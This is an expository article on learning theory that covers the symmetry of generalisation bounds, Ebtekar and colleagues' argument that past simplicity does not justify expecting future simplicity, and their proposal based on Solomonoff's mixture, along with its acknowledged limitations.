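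Working modulo 19, both $f_1(x)=x$ and $f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fit the data, but $f_1(0)=0$ and $f_2(0)=9$. Most people would guess $f_1$. The standard advice in learning theory is to prevent overfitting by choosing a small class. The functions $a_1x+a_0$ form a class that contains $f_1$, and the functions $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$ form a class that contains $f_2$. Each class has 361 members, so the union bound gives both the same guarantee. It limits the gap between training and test error, but it does not show which class will achieve a low training error on the next problem.

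The other types of bound have the same symmetry. Applying the same reversible transformation to the prior and the posterior in a PAC-Bayes bound leaves the divergence between them unchanged, so the penalty does not depend on whether the favoured functions look simple to us. Stability depends only on how much the output changes when the sample changes, not on what kind of function the output is.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple functions does not justify expecting them in future, because learning which functions to expect is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. However many problems came before, the evidence is equally compatible with any of the $19^{19}$ functions coming next. They apply this to evolution with a toy model, in which creatures are born with random functions and survive each day only if they answer correctly. If the first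 generation contains all functions equally often, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, when one in 19 survives.

Bounds can still be valid despite these results, but without an assumption about which problems occur, no theorem can guarantee in advance that a bound on the risk will be small. A held-out test has the same limit, since it can certify a low error only if training achieved one.

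One objection is that the count gives equal weight to functions that nobody will ever meet. Micah Goldblum, Andrew Gordon Wilson and two colleagues argued in 2024 that real datasets and neural networks share a bias towards low complexity, which is why a single type of model can work in many fields. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this, but ask which language the complexity is measured in and why the pattern should continue. The objection is enough to explain why networks already work on photographs, because the structure of photographs has been observed. Whether the pattern will continue matters more for claims about problems that nobody has seen.

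Their own proposal builds on an idea that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Let $\nu_i(x)$ be the probability that program $i$ assigns to the whole sequence of data $x$, and combine all programs with weights $w_i$ that shrink with the program's length:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),\qquad \ln\frac1{\xi(x)}\le\ln\frac1{\nu_i(x)}+\ln\frac1{w_i}.$$

The left side of the inequality is the total loss of the mixture. A program of 1,000 bits with weight $2^{-1000}$ can beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits over the whole sequence, or 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues also let the programs read everything the learner already has access to, so an instruction to download a known software library counts as short. They prove that another program can beat this mixture only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked.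 This guarantees that no method available to the learner would do much better than the mixture, but not that the mixture's predictions are accurate.

Several philosophers reject Solomonoff's method as a standard for prediction. One difficulty is that program length depends on the programming language, and any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. Letting the programs use all available information is meant to solve this, since a short program can then use any language the learner knows. The method also cannot be run exactly, because no program can decide in general whether another program will ever stop.

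The theorem holds only for the logarithmic loss, which rewards hedged predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for the error rate, because on some sequences the method gets every bit wrong, while one of the two constant answers, always 0 or always 1, would be right at least half the time. They regard such sequences as unnatural and conjecture that a modified guarantee holds. They say their evidence that modern networks resemble the mixture is preliminary. In wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up a disproportionately large region of weight space. It is not known whether this bias extends to short programs in general, or whether ordinary training follows it.
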